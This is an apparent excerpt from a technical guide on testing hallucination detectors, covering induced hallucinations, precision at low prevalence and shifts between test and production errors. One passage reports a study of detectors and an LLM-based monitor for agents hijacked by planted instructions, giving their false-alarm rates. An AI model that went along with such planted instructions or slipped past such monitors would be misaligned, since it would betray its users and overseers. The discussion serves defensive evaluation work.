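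Detectors that depend on the answering model are harder to test fairly. A probe uses activations that depend on the prompt, so it may learn to detect the weakened prompt, much as the probe above detected JSON. To avoid this, the team can put the finished answer after the production prompt, run the model over both and take the activations from that run. This removes the weakened prompt from the model's input, but the model is then processing text it might not have written under the production prompt.

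With repeated sampling, all the answers in a comparison should come from the same prompt, as they would in production. If the team compares a hallucinated answer from a weakened prompt with new answers from the production prompt, the new answers will often be refusals, and the detector will detect a disagreement caused by the change of prompt.

### Other ways to obtain hallucinations

Developers can also tell a model to hallucinate. *HaluEval* (2023), which made this approach well known, asked ChatGPT to write hallucinated answers and then filtered them. According to *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), the result was 30,000 generated examples plus 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people had labelled. When ChatGPT was asked to recognise the hallucinations, it was right 62.59% of the time in question answering. The method is cheap and works even with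 a model that would normally decline, but *HaluEval* acknowledges that the quality of its examples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that simply comparing an answer's wording with the reference answer reaches an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, even though HaluEval describes its hallucinated answers as highly similar to the true ones. A deployed detector has no reference answer, so this figure alone doesn't show that it could use the same shortcut. A better indication is that the paper's own probe had an AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model answered freely. The preprint gives conflicting results for RAGTruth, so these figures need confirmation, but the drop is large enough to make high scores on ready-made answers suspect.

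Two papers from 2024 tried to make artificial hallucinations more realistic. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, controlled both the kind of error and the style:

1. A person describes each pattern of hallucination and gives an example.
2. A language model reads sound answers in batches and condenses their style, including length and tone, into a short list of guidelines.
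3. A second model writes several hallucinated candidates that follow one of the patterns and the guidelines.
4. A judge model scores the candidates from 1 to 10 for how hallucinated and how plausible they are, and the best one goes into the set.

Detectors trained on these sets had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.938, compared with 0.613 for language models given only a prompt. This gap is less impressive than it looks, partly because the test answers came from the same model as the training answers. On answers from other models, F1 fell to 0.846. Each set also contained three hallucinated answers for every sound one. If the test portion kept this ratio and F1 was calculated with hallucinations as the positive class, a detector that flagged every answer would have scored 0.86, well above the prompted models' 0.613.

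Adding the style guidelines made the hallucinations only slightly harder to detect, lowering average F1 from 0.917 to 0.908. Leaving out the patterns made them much easier to detect, with an F1 of 0.973. The method's main advantage is therefore that a team can choose which kinds of error to test for. Xie and colleagues warn that their scores may not match performance in production, because people chose the patterns and the sets contain equal numbers of each.

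Zhang and colleagues instead had GPT-4 rewrite a chatbot's own responses without telling it which errors to introduce. The resulting mix of errors was fairly realistic. The most common error was an added attribute, such as an unsupported detail about a film already under discussion. It accounted for 53% of the errors in the hallucinated rewrites, 54% in the chatbot's ordinary responses and 44% in HaluEval's examples.

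They then trained a small model, T5-base, on the rewrites and tested it on 312 ordinary GPT-4 responses with human labels. The model reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.762. The same model trained on HaluEval's examples reached 0.702, and the best detector without such training reached 0.687. This is better evidence than Xie and colleagues offer, because the test responses were not generated specially for the test.

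A rewrite cost less than one cent, compared with 20 cents for a human label. But Zhang and colleagues meant their data for training, where some wrong labels do little harm. In a test set, someone still has to check each rewrite, which cancels most of the saving. For future work, Zhang and colleagues suggested changing the prompt to make hallucinations more or less likely, and weakening the prompt is one way to make them more likely.

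Later work also generates both classes. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, introduces PALE, which gives a strong model such as Claude one prompt for truthful answers and another for hallucinated ones, then filters the results. For each class, PALE models the typical pattern of activations in an open-weight model. It scores a new answer by how much closer the answer's activations are to one pattern than to the other.

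With Llama-3.1, PALE had an AUC of 0.80 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method. On CoQA, which has conversational questions about a passage, PALE's AUC was only 0.58, while a simple measure of how similar repeated answers are had 0.74. Ten prompt templates gave similar results, so a team wouldn't need to spend long on the prompt's wording.

PALE labels each answer according to the prompt that produced it, and only a model checks the labels. This is tolerable because Li and colleagues use the generated answers only for training, and test on answers that the model wrote normally. If a detector learned shortcuts from the training data, they would tend to lower its test score rather than inflate it. If a team used PALE's generated answers as its test set, the same shortcuts could inflate the score.

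*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) still uses direct editing, injecting controlled errors into source texts. This method records exactly which words are wrong. Developers can also keep generating new examples, so the test is less likely to have appeared in a detector's training data. A detector's score on injected errors may not carry over to natural ones.

An even simpler method is to keep the production prompt and have an older or smaller model answer it. The model makes errors without being asked to, but they may be too easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues compared a GPT-3.5 detector's results on four datasets, and its F1 fell from 0.78 on the output of systems from around 2020 to 0.13 on a set that included GPT-4's output. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the age of the models probably explains only part of the drop. A weaker model also can't supply test cases for a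 probe trained on the production model's activations.

Using harder queries changes the least, because the production model still answers under the production prompt. HaluEval-Wild, for instance, selects real user queries that are likely to cause failures. Belikova and Rykov group this method with withholding documents and call the results semi-natural, because the model makes the errors itself but under arranged conditions. They caution that such sets contain too many of the failures those conditions cause. *HalluLens* similarly argues that HaluEval 2.0's emphasis on edge cases may overstate how common hallucinations are in real use.

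A team with a working application should probably try harder queries first and add weakened prompts if those don't produce enough hallucinations. Edits and explicit instructions can add examples of specific errors that the model rarely makes.

### The retailer's 400 answers

The retailer's team draws 300 queries for its final test and withholds the relevant help page for 150 of them. The team runs every query with three prompts, and labellers check all 900 answers. They find 200 hallucinated answers: 30 from the production prompt, 70 from the mildly weakened one and 100 from the strongly weakened one. Finding 200 in live traffic would have taken about 20,000 checks.

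The production prompt's rate in this test is 10%, ten times the rate in live traffic, because the team withheld so many pages. From the 700 sound answers, the team then draws as many for each prompt as there are hallucinated ones. All these figures are invented:

| | Production prompt | Mildly weakened | Strongly weakened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious unsupported addition | 8 | 42 | 70 | 120 |
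| Obvious contradiction | 4 | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| Subtle unsupported addition | 8 | 9 | 5 | 22 |
| Subtle contradiction | 10 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| **All hallucinated answers** | **30** | **70** | **100** | **200** |
| Sound answers | 30 | 70 | 100 | 200 |
| **Total** | **60** | **140** | **200** | **400** |

Forty of the 200 sound answers contain a refusal phrase, as do 24 of the 200 hallucinated ones, in which the assistant says it can't find something and then guesses. The one-line program from the bad test set would flag 176 of the hallucinated answers and 160 of the sound ones. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of the recall and the share of sound answers it doesn't flag. The program's AUC was 0.965 on the bad set and is 0.54 here, within the range that chance would produce.

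The set contains 160 obvious hallucinations and only 40 subtle ones, and the mix depends heavily on the prompt. Under the strongly weakened prompt, 92 of 100 hallucinations are obvious, compared with 12 of 30 under the production prompt. Forty cases give only a rough estimate of recall on subtle errors. If a detector caught 20 of them, the 95% interval for recall would run from 0.34 to 0.66. The team would do better to narrow this interval by collecting more answers from the production prompt, where 18 of the 30 hallucinations are subtle, than from the strongly weakened one.

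## What happens to precision when hallucinations are rare

As before, a "hallucination" is an unsupported statement unless a study defines it otherwise. On the retailer's 400-answer test, the detector flags 168 of the 200 hallucinated answers and 10 of the 200 sound ones. (All the retailer's figures are invented.) Of its 178 flags, 168 are right, so its precision is 94%. But half of the test answers are hallucinated, compared with 1% of live answers. On live traffic, most of its flags would therefore be wrong, even if it caught the same share of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged the same share of sound ones.

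### The formula

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Out of N answers, πN are hallucinated, and the detector flags πNR of them. The other (1 − π)N are sound, and it flags (1 − π)NF of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the total, and N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With R = 0.84 and F = 0.05, precision at 50% prevalence is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.025), or 94%. At 1% it is 0.0084 / (0.0084 + 0.0495), or 14.5%. The same detector gives these results at other prevalences:

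| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per hallucinated answer caught | Flags per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.4% | 0.06 | 44,500 |
| 20% | 80.8% | 0.24 | 20,800 |
| 10% | 65.1% | 0.54 | 12,900 |
| 5% | 46.9% | 1.1 | 8,950 |
| 2% | 25.5% | 2.9 | 6,580 |
| 1% | 14.5% | 5.9 | 5,790 |
| 0.3% | 4.8% | 20 | 5,237 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 59 | 5,079 |

As hallucinations become rarer, the number of flags levels off near 5,000 because almost all of them come from sound answers. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many hallucinations the detector catches. Based on its test results, the retailer's team would expect 5,790 flags a month, but it sees 5,460. The missing 330 are hallucinated answers that the detector fails to flag because its recall on live traffic is only 0.51. The team could easily mistake this 6% shortfall for ordinary variation.

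The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that an answer is hallucinated, multiplied by R/F. For this detector, R/F is 16.8, so odds of 1 to 99 become 16.8 to 99. When hallucinations are rare, improving recall raises precision only slightly. Perfect recall would raise it from 14.5% to 16.8%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 25%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.85%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) gives the same formula for predicting cardiac arrests and other rare events, and notes that precision approaches zero as prevalence does, unless the false positive rate is extremely small.

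Whether 14.5% precision is good enough depends on what happens to flagged answers. If staff review them, about one in seven will be hallucinated, compared with one in 100 if they read answers at random. If the application blocks them, it withholds about six sound answers for every hallucinated one. According to Bulgakov and Turchin, acting on flags saves money only if handling a flag costs less than the precision multiplied by the cost of a missed hallucination. This assumes that acting on a correct flag always prevents the harm. At 14.5% precision, a check that costs €1 saves money only if a missed hallucination costs the retailer more than about €7.

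The 14.5% estimate is rough, mainly because the test contains only 200 sound answers. The detector flagged ten of them, which gives a 95% interval of 2.4% to 9.0% for the false positive rate, so precision at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from 9% to 26%. Varying recall across its interval of 0.78 to 0.89 moves precision only between 13.6% and 15.2%. Even if the detector had flagged none of the 200 sound answers, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8%, which would mean a precision of about 32%. A team may therefore learn more about precision by labelling more sound answers than by collecting more hallucinations, and sound answers are far easier to find.

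### Recovering the false positive rate from published scores

Many papers report precision and recall but not the false positive rate. Rearranging the formula gives it:

F = R(1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π)

Here P is the published precision and π is the prevalence in the test set. On a balanced set, the last factor is 1, so a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.96 imply a false positive rate of 0.90 × 0.04 / 0.96 = 0.0375. With this rate and a prevalence of 1%, the first formula gives a precision of about 20%.

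In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) report scores in this range for language models that judge computer code. Their benchmark, Delulu, consists of 1,951 pairs of code completions in seven programming languages. Each pair has one correct completion and one that contains a hallucination, which here means an invented method, parameter, variable or import. The researchers ran both completions and kept a pair only if the correct one worked and the hallucinated one failed with the expected error. Each model judged the two completions separately, so half of the completions it judged contained a hallucination.

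The last column below applies the formula at the retailer's prevalence of 1%. Code assistants may well hallucinate more often than that.

| Judge | Recall | Precision on Delulu | False positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.716 | 0.774 | 0.209 | 3% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.836 | 0.934 | 0.059 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.865 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.912 | 0.967 | 0.031 | 23% |
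| Claude-4.5-Opus | 0.938 | 0.981 | 0.018 | 34% |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 0.870 | 0.986 | 0.012 | 42% |

Erfanian and colleagues also report the share of correct completions that each judge accepted, which can be used to check the rearranged formula. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.031, which matches the judge's acceptance of 96.9% of the correct completions.

On Delulu, the stronger judges are rarely wrong when they flag a completion, which the paper says is what matters for a checker that developers rely on. But if only 1% of completions contained hallucinations, more than half of every judge's flags would be wrong. Claude-4.5-Opus has the best F1 score on Delulu, but at 1% prevalence Claude-4.6-Sonnet would have both higher precision and a higher F1, because it wrongly flags fewer correct completions. This reversal isn't firmly established, because it is based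 on about 23 wrong flags for Sonnet and 35 for Opus, some of them on the same code judged more than once.

The figures in the last column could be too low for ordinary code. Erfanian and colleagues selected difficult pairs, in which at least one of four judges had accepted the altered version or at least two had rejected the correct one. Judges probably raise fewer false alarms on code that wasn't selected for difficulty.

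Rounding also matters when precision is high. A published precision of 0.96 could be anything from 0.955 to 0.965, so the precision calculated for 1% prevalence could be anything from 18% to 22%. The calculation also requires that precision, recall and prevalence all count the same unit, such as whole answers, and that hallucinations are the positive class. Hallucinations are not the positive class in the scores from OpenAI's guardrail tutorial.

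### Why accuracy and ROC curves still look good

Accuracy is the share of all answers that the detector classifies correctly. On the balanced test, the retailer's detector classifies 358 of 400 answers correctly, or 89.5%. With the same recall and false positive rate at 1% prevalence, its accuracy would rise to 94.9%, but its precision would fall to 14.5%. A program that flags nothing would have an even higher accuracy of 99% at that prevalence.

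That program's AUC would be only 0.50, which *HalluScan* gives for any rule that always predicts the more common class. A rule that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. So the baseline for the retailer's 14.5% precision is 1%, and the baseline for its 94% on the balanced test is 50%.

AUC gives a low score to the program that flags nothing, but it doesn't show how precision falls with prevalence. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Neither rate depends on prevalence, so adding more sound answers of the same kind leaves the curve unchanged. The area also covers false positive rates from 0 to 1, most of which no team would accept. For half its flags to be right at 1% prevalence, a detector needs a false positive rate of at most 1%, so only the leftmost 1% of the plot matters.

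A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compared it with the ROC curve using simulated scores. They tested several artificial classifiers on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. The ROC curves stayed the same, but the precision-recall curves dropped. At the threshold where one classifier caught half of the positives, its false positives rose from 160 to 1,600 and its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The baseline of the precision-recall curve, which is the precision of random guessing, equals the prevalence, so it fell from 0.5 to 0.09.

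Two classifiers in the same simulation had the same AUC, 0.8, but only one put mostly true positives at the top of its ranking. The score distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier used imply that, with ten negatives for every positive, a threshold that catches a fifth of the positives gives that classifier a precision of 93% and the other 27%. A team that can review only a few flags would much prefer the first.

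The choice of curve also changed which program looked better on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search for microRNA genes on a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a prevalence of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the highest area under the ROC curve, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder's area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, was 0.106, about twice RNAmicro's 0.054.

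A precision-recall curve can still mislead if the test set has the wrong prevalence. A curve drawn directly from the retailer's balanced test would look excellent. The team has to use the formula above to recalculate precision at each threshold for a prevalence of 1%. It shouldn't make hallucinations rare by discarding hallucinated answers, because keeping only two alongside the 200 sound answers would leave just two cases for measuring recall.

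### Two studies with about 2% positives

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, did this recalculation for detectors that look for AI agents diverted from their task by planted instructions. In eleven earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

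The researchers then tested their own detectors on a nearly balanced set of 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192. Its precision would be about 80% on this set, but at 2% prevalence it was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. A second detector had a higher AUC (0.936) and a lower recall (0.682), but its false positive rate was only 0.045. Its precision at 2% prevalence was 23.8%, about three times the first detector's.

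They also recalculated the area under the first detector's precision-recall curve at several prevalences. It was 0.523 at 10%, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, while the AUC did not change. An earlier version of the study reached each prevalence by randomly discarding attacked sessions, which made the confidence interval for the 2% figure about two and a half times as wide as reweighting did. Abbasi and colleagues still report AUC alongside the newer measure, partly because other researchers have questioned the general preference for precision-recall curves when positives are rare.

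In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained detectors on a model's internal activations to find the exact token (a word or part of a word) where a hallucination begins. Positives really were rare in their main test set, where hallucinations began at 265 of 10,985 tokens, or 2.4%. This is a share of tokens, so it can't be compared with the retailer's 1% of answers.

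Three detectors had AUCs between 0.895 and 0.931, but their areas under the precision-recall curve were only 0.33 to 0.37. Those areas are still about 15 times the baseline of 0.024, so the detectors had found a real signal. At its chosen threshold, the simplest detector had a recall of 0.39 and a precision of 0.32, which means about two thirds of its flags were wrong. The rearranged formula gives it a false positive rate of only about 2%. Its precision was low partly because the task counts a flag that is one token late as both a miss and a false alarm.

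On a second test set, where only 0.48% of tokens were starting points, the same kind of detector had a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.26. Its false positive rate was about 0.5%, a quarter of the earlier figure, so the lower precision doesn't mean that it flagged sound text more often. Gupta and Buscaldi attribute the weaker results on this set partly to the rarity of positives. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 57 positive tokens and each detector was trained only once.

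### The mix of sound answers

All these calculations assume that the false positive rate stays the same when the prevalence changes. It does if the sound answers are of the same kind. But a detector may rarely flag a plain statement of the return limit and often flag an answer that adds friendly advice. Its overall rate is then an average, weighted by how common each kind is:

F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

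where w₁ is the first kind's share of all sound answers and F₁ is the false positive rate on that kind.

Abbasi and colleagues' first detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which in their study were harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 11.7% when all the negatives were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were hard, and 3.9% when all of them were. Prevalence and recall were the same in all three cases, so a precision figure means little without a description of the negatives used to calculate it.

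The false positive rate can vary even more between datasets. Abbasi and colleagues also tested an existing monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, the monitor wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31.3% in another. Its precision at 2% prevalence was therefore 32% on the first and 5.4% on the second. A team that relied on the first benchmark's rate would badly underestimate false alarms on traffic like the second.

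A legal chatbot shows what hard negatives look like in conversation. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, collected 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints. They ran two existing detectors on them, LettuceDetect and HHEM 2.1, as well as their own:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.969 | 0.306 |
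| HHEM 2.1 | 0.984 | 0.279 |
| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o mini | 0.943 | 0.543 |

The conversations had about four hallucinations each over an average of seven turns, so rarity can't explain the low precision here. Anaokar and colleagues found that the two existing detectors flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as the comment that a doctor should have given the correct medicine. These remarks weren't in the retrieved legal documents, but they weren't claims about the law either. HalluDetect scores the severity of each suspicious passage from 1 to 5 and drops those below 4, so it can drop a closing offer of further help and still flag an unsupported telephone number.

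The comparison probably favours HalluDetect. Annotators made the reference labels by reviewing its output and adding the hallucinations it had missed, so they may have been inclined to accept its standard for what counts as a hallucination. HalluDetect also raises false alarms. In one case, it flagged an email address because it didn't appear in the legal documents, although the user had supplied it earlier in the conversation. The retailer's detector could make the same mistake whenever the assistant repeats a customer's order number.

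Suppose 10% of the retailer's sound answers include advice such as "keep your receipt", which no help page mentions. The detector flags 32% of these and 2% of the other sound answers, so its overall false positive rate is 5%. If none of the sound answers in the test had included advice, the team would have measured a false positive rate of 2% and expected a precision of 30% in production, about twice the 14.5% it gets with the real mix. If the company rewrote the production prompt so that half of the sound answers included advice, the false positive rate would rise to 17% and precision would fall to about 5%, even if recall stayed at 0.84.

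In this example, the false positive rate is 5% both in the test and on live traffic. A real team can't assume the two rates will match, especially if it has filled its test with sound answers from a weakened prompt that are long and confident. To estimate the live rate, it should label each sound answer by kind, report a false positive rate for each kind, and weight those rates by how common the kinds are in a random sample of live answers. The sample doesn't have to contain any hallucinations, so a few hundred answers are enough for a first estimate.

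The team also has to decide whether "keep your receipt" counts as a hallucination. Strictly, the help pages don't support it. If labellers counted it, another 9,900 answers a month would be labelled hallucinated, and the prevalence would rise from 1% to 10.9%. If recall on the original hallucinations matched the test's 0.84, the detector would raise the same 5,790 flags, but 4,008 of them would be correct. Precision would rise from 14.5% to 69%, while recall would fall from 0.84 to 0.37.

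## Whether scores on induced hallucinations hold for natural ones

The precision formula corrects only for the difference in prevalence between the retailer's test and its live traffic. It keeps recall at 0.84 and the false positive rate at 0.05, which is right only if the detector's scores for hallucinated answers have the same distribution in production as in the test, and likewise for sound answers. Researchers call this situation label shift, because the proportions of the two labels change while the distribution of answers within each label stays the same.

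The previous section showed how the assumption can fail for sound answers. It is at least as likely to fail for hallucinated answers, because the team produced most of these by removing the safeguards that determine which hallucinations customers see. Belikova and Rykov treat a score as describing a detector and a benchmark together, and they consider scores from two benchmarks directly comparable only if, among other things, the benchmarks' examples are similar enough.

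In this section, "hallucination" means an unsupported statement unless a study defines it otherwise. All the retailer's figures are still invented.

### Safeguards remove obvious errors first

An instruction to decline works best when the sources clearly lack the answer, such as when no help page mentions delivery to Norway. It does little to prevent errors when the model has a relevant page to answer from, such as saying that any shoes can be returned when the page allows only unworn ones. Developers also tend to notice and fix obvious failures before launch.

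Suppose a weakened prompt would produce 5,000 hallucinated answers a month on the retailer's live traffic, 4,000 of them obvious and 1,000 subtle. The production prompt prevents 95% of the obvious ones but only 20% of the subtle ones, which leaves 200 obvious and 800 subtle. The total falls to 1,000, and the subtle share rises from 20% to 80%.

In the weakened-prompt test, the detector caught 152 of the 160 obvious hallucinations (0.95) and 16 of the 40 subtle ones (0.40). If *w* is the share of hallucinations that are obvious, overall recall is:

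recall = w × 0.95 + (1 − w) × 0.40

| | Share obvious | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened-prompt test | 80% | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Production | 20% | 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40 | 0.51 |

The detector's recall on each kind of error is the same in both rows, and only the mix of errors differs. Each shift of ten percentage points from obvious to subtle errors lowers overall recall by 5.5 points.

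Real detectors also do better on more severe errors. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several statistics computed from a model's internal states on hallucinations at three levels of severity, and every statistic detected the more severe ones better.

### What the wrong recall does to the retailer's estimates

Suppose the retailer's staff check all 5,460 flags from one month and confirm 510 of them. The team believes the detector catches 84% of hallucinations, so it divides 510 by 0.84 and concludes that the assistant produced about 607 hallucinations, of which the detector missed 97. The assistant actually produced 1,000, and the detector missed 490 of them.

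The team can't see the mistake from the flags alone. A prevalence of 0.6% with a recall of 0.84 would produce the same 510 correct flags as a prevalence of 1% with a recall of 0.51. The precision of 9.3% is lower than the 14.5% the team would have expected at 1% prevalence, but the team could attribute that to having fewer hallucinations than it thought. To tell the two explanations apart, it has to check some answers that the detector didn't flag.

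The team can improve its estimate by sorting the confirmed flags into obvious and subtle errors. It would find 190 obvious and 320 subtle ones. Dividing each count by the detector's recall for that kind of error gives 190 / 0.95 + 320 / 0.40 = 200 + 800 = 1,000, which is the correct total.

This correction is imprecise because the recall of 0.40 comes from only 40 cases. The recall's 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.57, so the estimated total could be between about 760 and 1,490. The correction also assumes that subtle errors from a weakened prompt are as easy to detect as those from the production prompt. Two categories may be too coarse for this assumption to hold, because "subtle" covers both dropped conditions and slightly wrong numbers, and a detector may be good at catching one and bad at the other.

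The test itself contains a warning, which the team would see if it calculated recall separately for each prompt:

| Prompt | Obvious errors caught | Subtle errors caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly weakened | 87 of 92 | 3 of 8 | 0.90 |
| Mildly weakened | 53 of 56 | 6 of 14 | 0.84 |
| Production | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 | 0.63 |

Recall falls as the prompt gets closer to the one customers use. The last figure, 0.63, rests on only 30 cases, but its interval of 0.44 to 0.80 lies entirely below the interval for the strongly weakened prompt, 0.82 to 0.95. Recall on live traffic is probably lower still, because the team withheld the relevant help page for half the queries, which produced more obvious errors than the production prompt normally does.

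### A detector trained on planted errors and tested on real ones

The retailer's loss of recall is a made-up example. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured what happened in a real case, using reviews of scientific papers. They counted a claim in a review as a hallucination if the paper under review contradicted it or didn't support it.

To get training data, they took human-written reviews from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and had a language model insert errors into individual sentences. The instructions came from a taxonomy of 265 entries under nine headings, including wrong numbers, swapped names, faulty reasoning and exaggeration. A model first checked that the error suited the sentence. For example, a wrong number had to go into a sentence that already contained a number. The edits kept the original style, and a model checked afterward that the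 meaning had changed.

Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned open-weight models on the edited ICLR reviews from 2024 and tested the models on 1,161 unedited NeurIPS reviews from the same year. Two experts had already compared these reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20 reviews (1.7%).

The detector based on Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews, including all 20 that contained hallucinations. Its recall was 100%, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 100%. It also flagged 252 of the 1,141 sound reviews, a false positive rate of 22.1%, so its precision was about 7%.

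The next table compares these results with scores on planted errors in NeurIPS reviews. The false positive rates for planted errors are calculated from the published precision and recall. (The published accuracies imply that half of the reviews in that test contained a planted error.)

| Detector | Recall, planted errors | False positive rate, planted errors | Recall, real errors | False positive rate, real errors |
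|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 0.92 | about 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The two fine-tuned detectors' recall held for real errors. There were only 20 real cases, and neither detector's recall on them differed from its recall on planted errors by more than chance would explain. Qwen3-32B, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, did much better on the real errors than on the planted ones, so natural errors aren't always harder to detect.

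The false positive rates carried over less well. For the fine-tuned detectors, they rose from 0.13 to 0.22 and from 0.11 to 0.23, even though people wrote the sound reviews in both tests. One possible reason is that the sound reviews in the test with planted errors were tidier than average. To avoid starting from unreliable reviews, Lin and colleagues planted errors only in those that agreed with the conference's summary of the reviews. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate fell from about 0.8 to 0.33. That change is so large that differences in how the two tests supplied the papers or worded the prompts may also have contributed.

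Claude Opus 4.7, which was given a prompt but no fine-tuning, caught 17 of the 20 hallucinations and raised three false alarms. Its recall was 85%, with an interval of 62% to 97%, so it may not really be worse than the fine-tuned detector's. Its precision was also 85%. A conference using it would have had to check 20 flagged reviews to find 17 hallucinations, while one using the fine-tuned detector would have had to check 272 to find all 20. Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model.

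Lin and colleagues also ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, checked 200 consecutive flags, and confirmed 11. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another wrote "minimizes" where the paper's method maximizes. Lin and colleagues take such cases as evidence that real errors follow the patterns in their taxonomy. The 11 cases show that those patterns occur, but not how common other patterns are, because a detector trained on the taxonomy will mostly find errors that fit it.

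There are reasons to expect less from a weakened-prompt test than from this study. Human reviewers made the study's real errors, and no system prompt filtered out the obvious ones. The planted errors were also small edits that kept the original style, closer to the retailer's subtle errors than to an invented delivery charge. The experts could also have missed the subtlest hallucinations, which would make every recall in the right half of the table too high. Lin and colleagues warn that natural errors may involve complex reasoning failures that are hard to imitate by editing a sentence.

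### Hallucinations from real conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, argue that researchers should avoid induced hallucinations altogether when testing detectors. Prompting a model to write plausible falsehoods, as *HaluEval* did, produces different text from what the model writes when answering normally. They consider it better to collect a model's ordinary mistakes on questions from existing datasets, but they say those questions are simpler and less varied than the ones people really ask.

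This criticism applies only partly to a weakened-prompt test. The retailer's team takes its questions from customers and doesn't tell the model to hallucinate, but the model still answers under instructions that it never gets in conversations with customers.

Ren and colleagues built an alternative from a public collection of a million conversations that people had with language models between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and removed unsafe content, very short or long questions, and topics such as stories and code, where annotators can't easily judge correctness. They grouped the rest by subject and chose 400 typical conversations. Annotators checked all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4%). Hallucinations here include false statements, contradictions within the conversation and answers that don't address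 the question.

Six open-weight models served as detectors, with a prompt but no examples:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.9% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.1% | 53.9% |

These are poor results. A program that flags every answer would get an F1 score of 0.48 on this set. Mistral-7B scored 0.38, and the best detector, Qwen-3-32B, scored 0.64. A majority vote among several models didn't beat the best single model, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the models making the same mistakes.

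Ren and colleagues didn't run the same detectors on an induced set, so the low scores don't show that induced hallucinations are easier to detect. The detectors had no source documents to check against, and many of the questions involved arithmetic or dates. ChatGPT also did badly on *HaluEval*'s induced hallucinations. The conversations are real, but they come from 2023 models and aren't a random sample of use. The retailer's team would learn more from a sample of its own traffic.

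### How changing the prompt changes the errors

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model makes under one prompt but not another. They used general-knowledge questions and counted any answer that differed from the dataset's as a hallucination, so the hallucinations they studied are false statements rather than unsupported ones.

First, they asked each question six times after three sample questions with answers. If the model was right every time, they assumed that it knew the answer. They then asked the known questions again with a single sample question and one of four kinds of prompt:

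- The truthful prompts asked for accurate, fact-based answers.
- The persona prompts imitated a particular kind of speaker, such as a hesitant user.
- The realistic prompts resembled ordinary requests for help.
- The Alice-Bob prompt contained spelling mistakes and described a weak student who needed only half marks on a difficult test.

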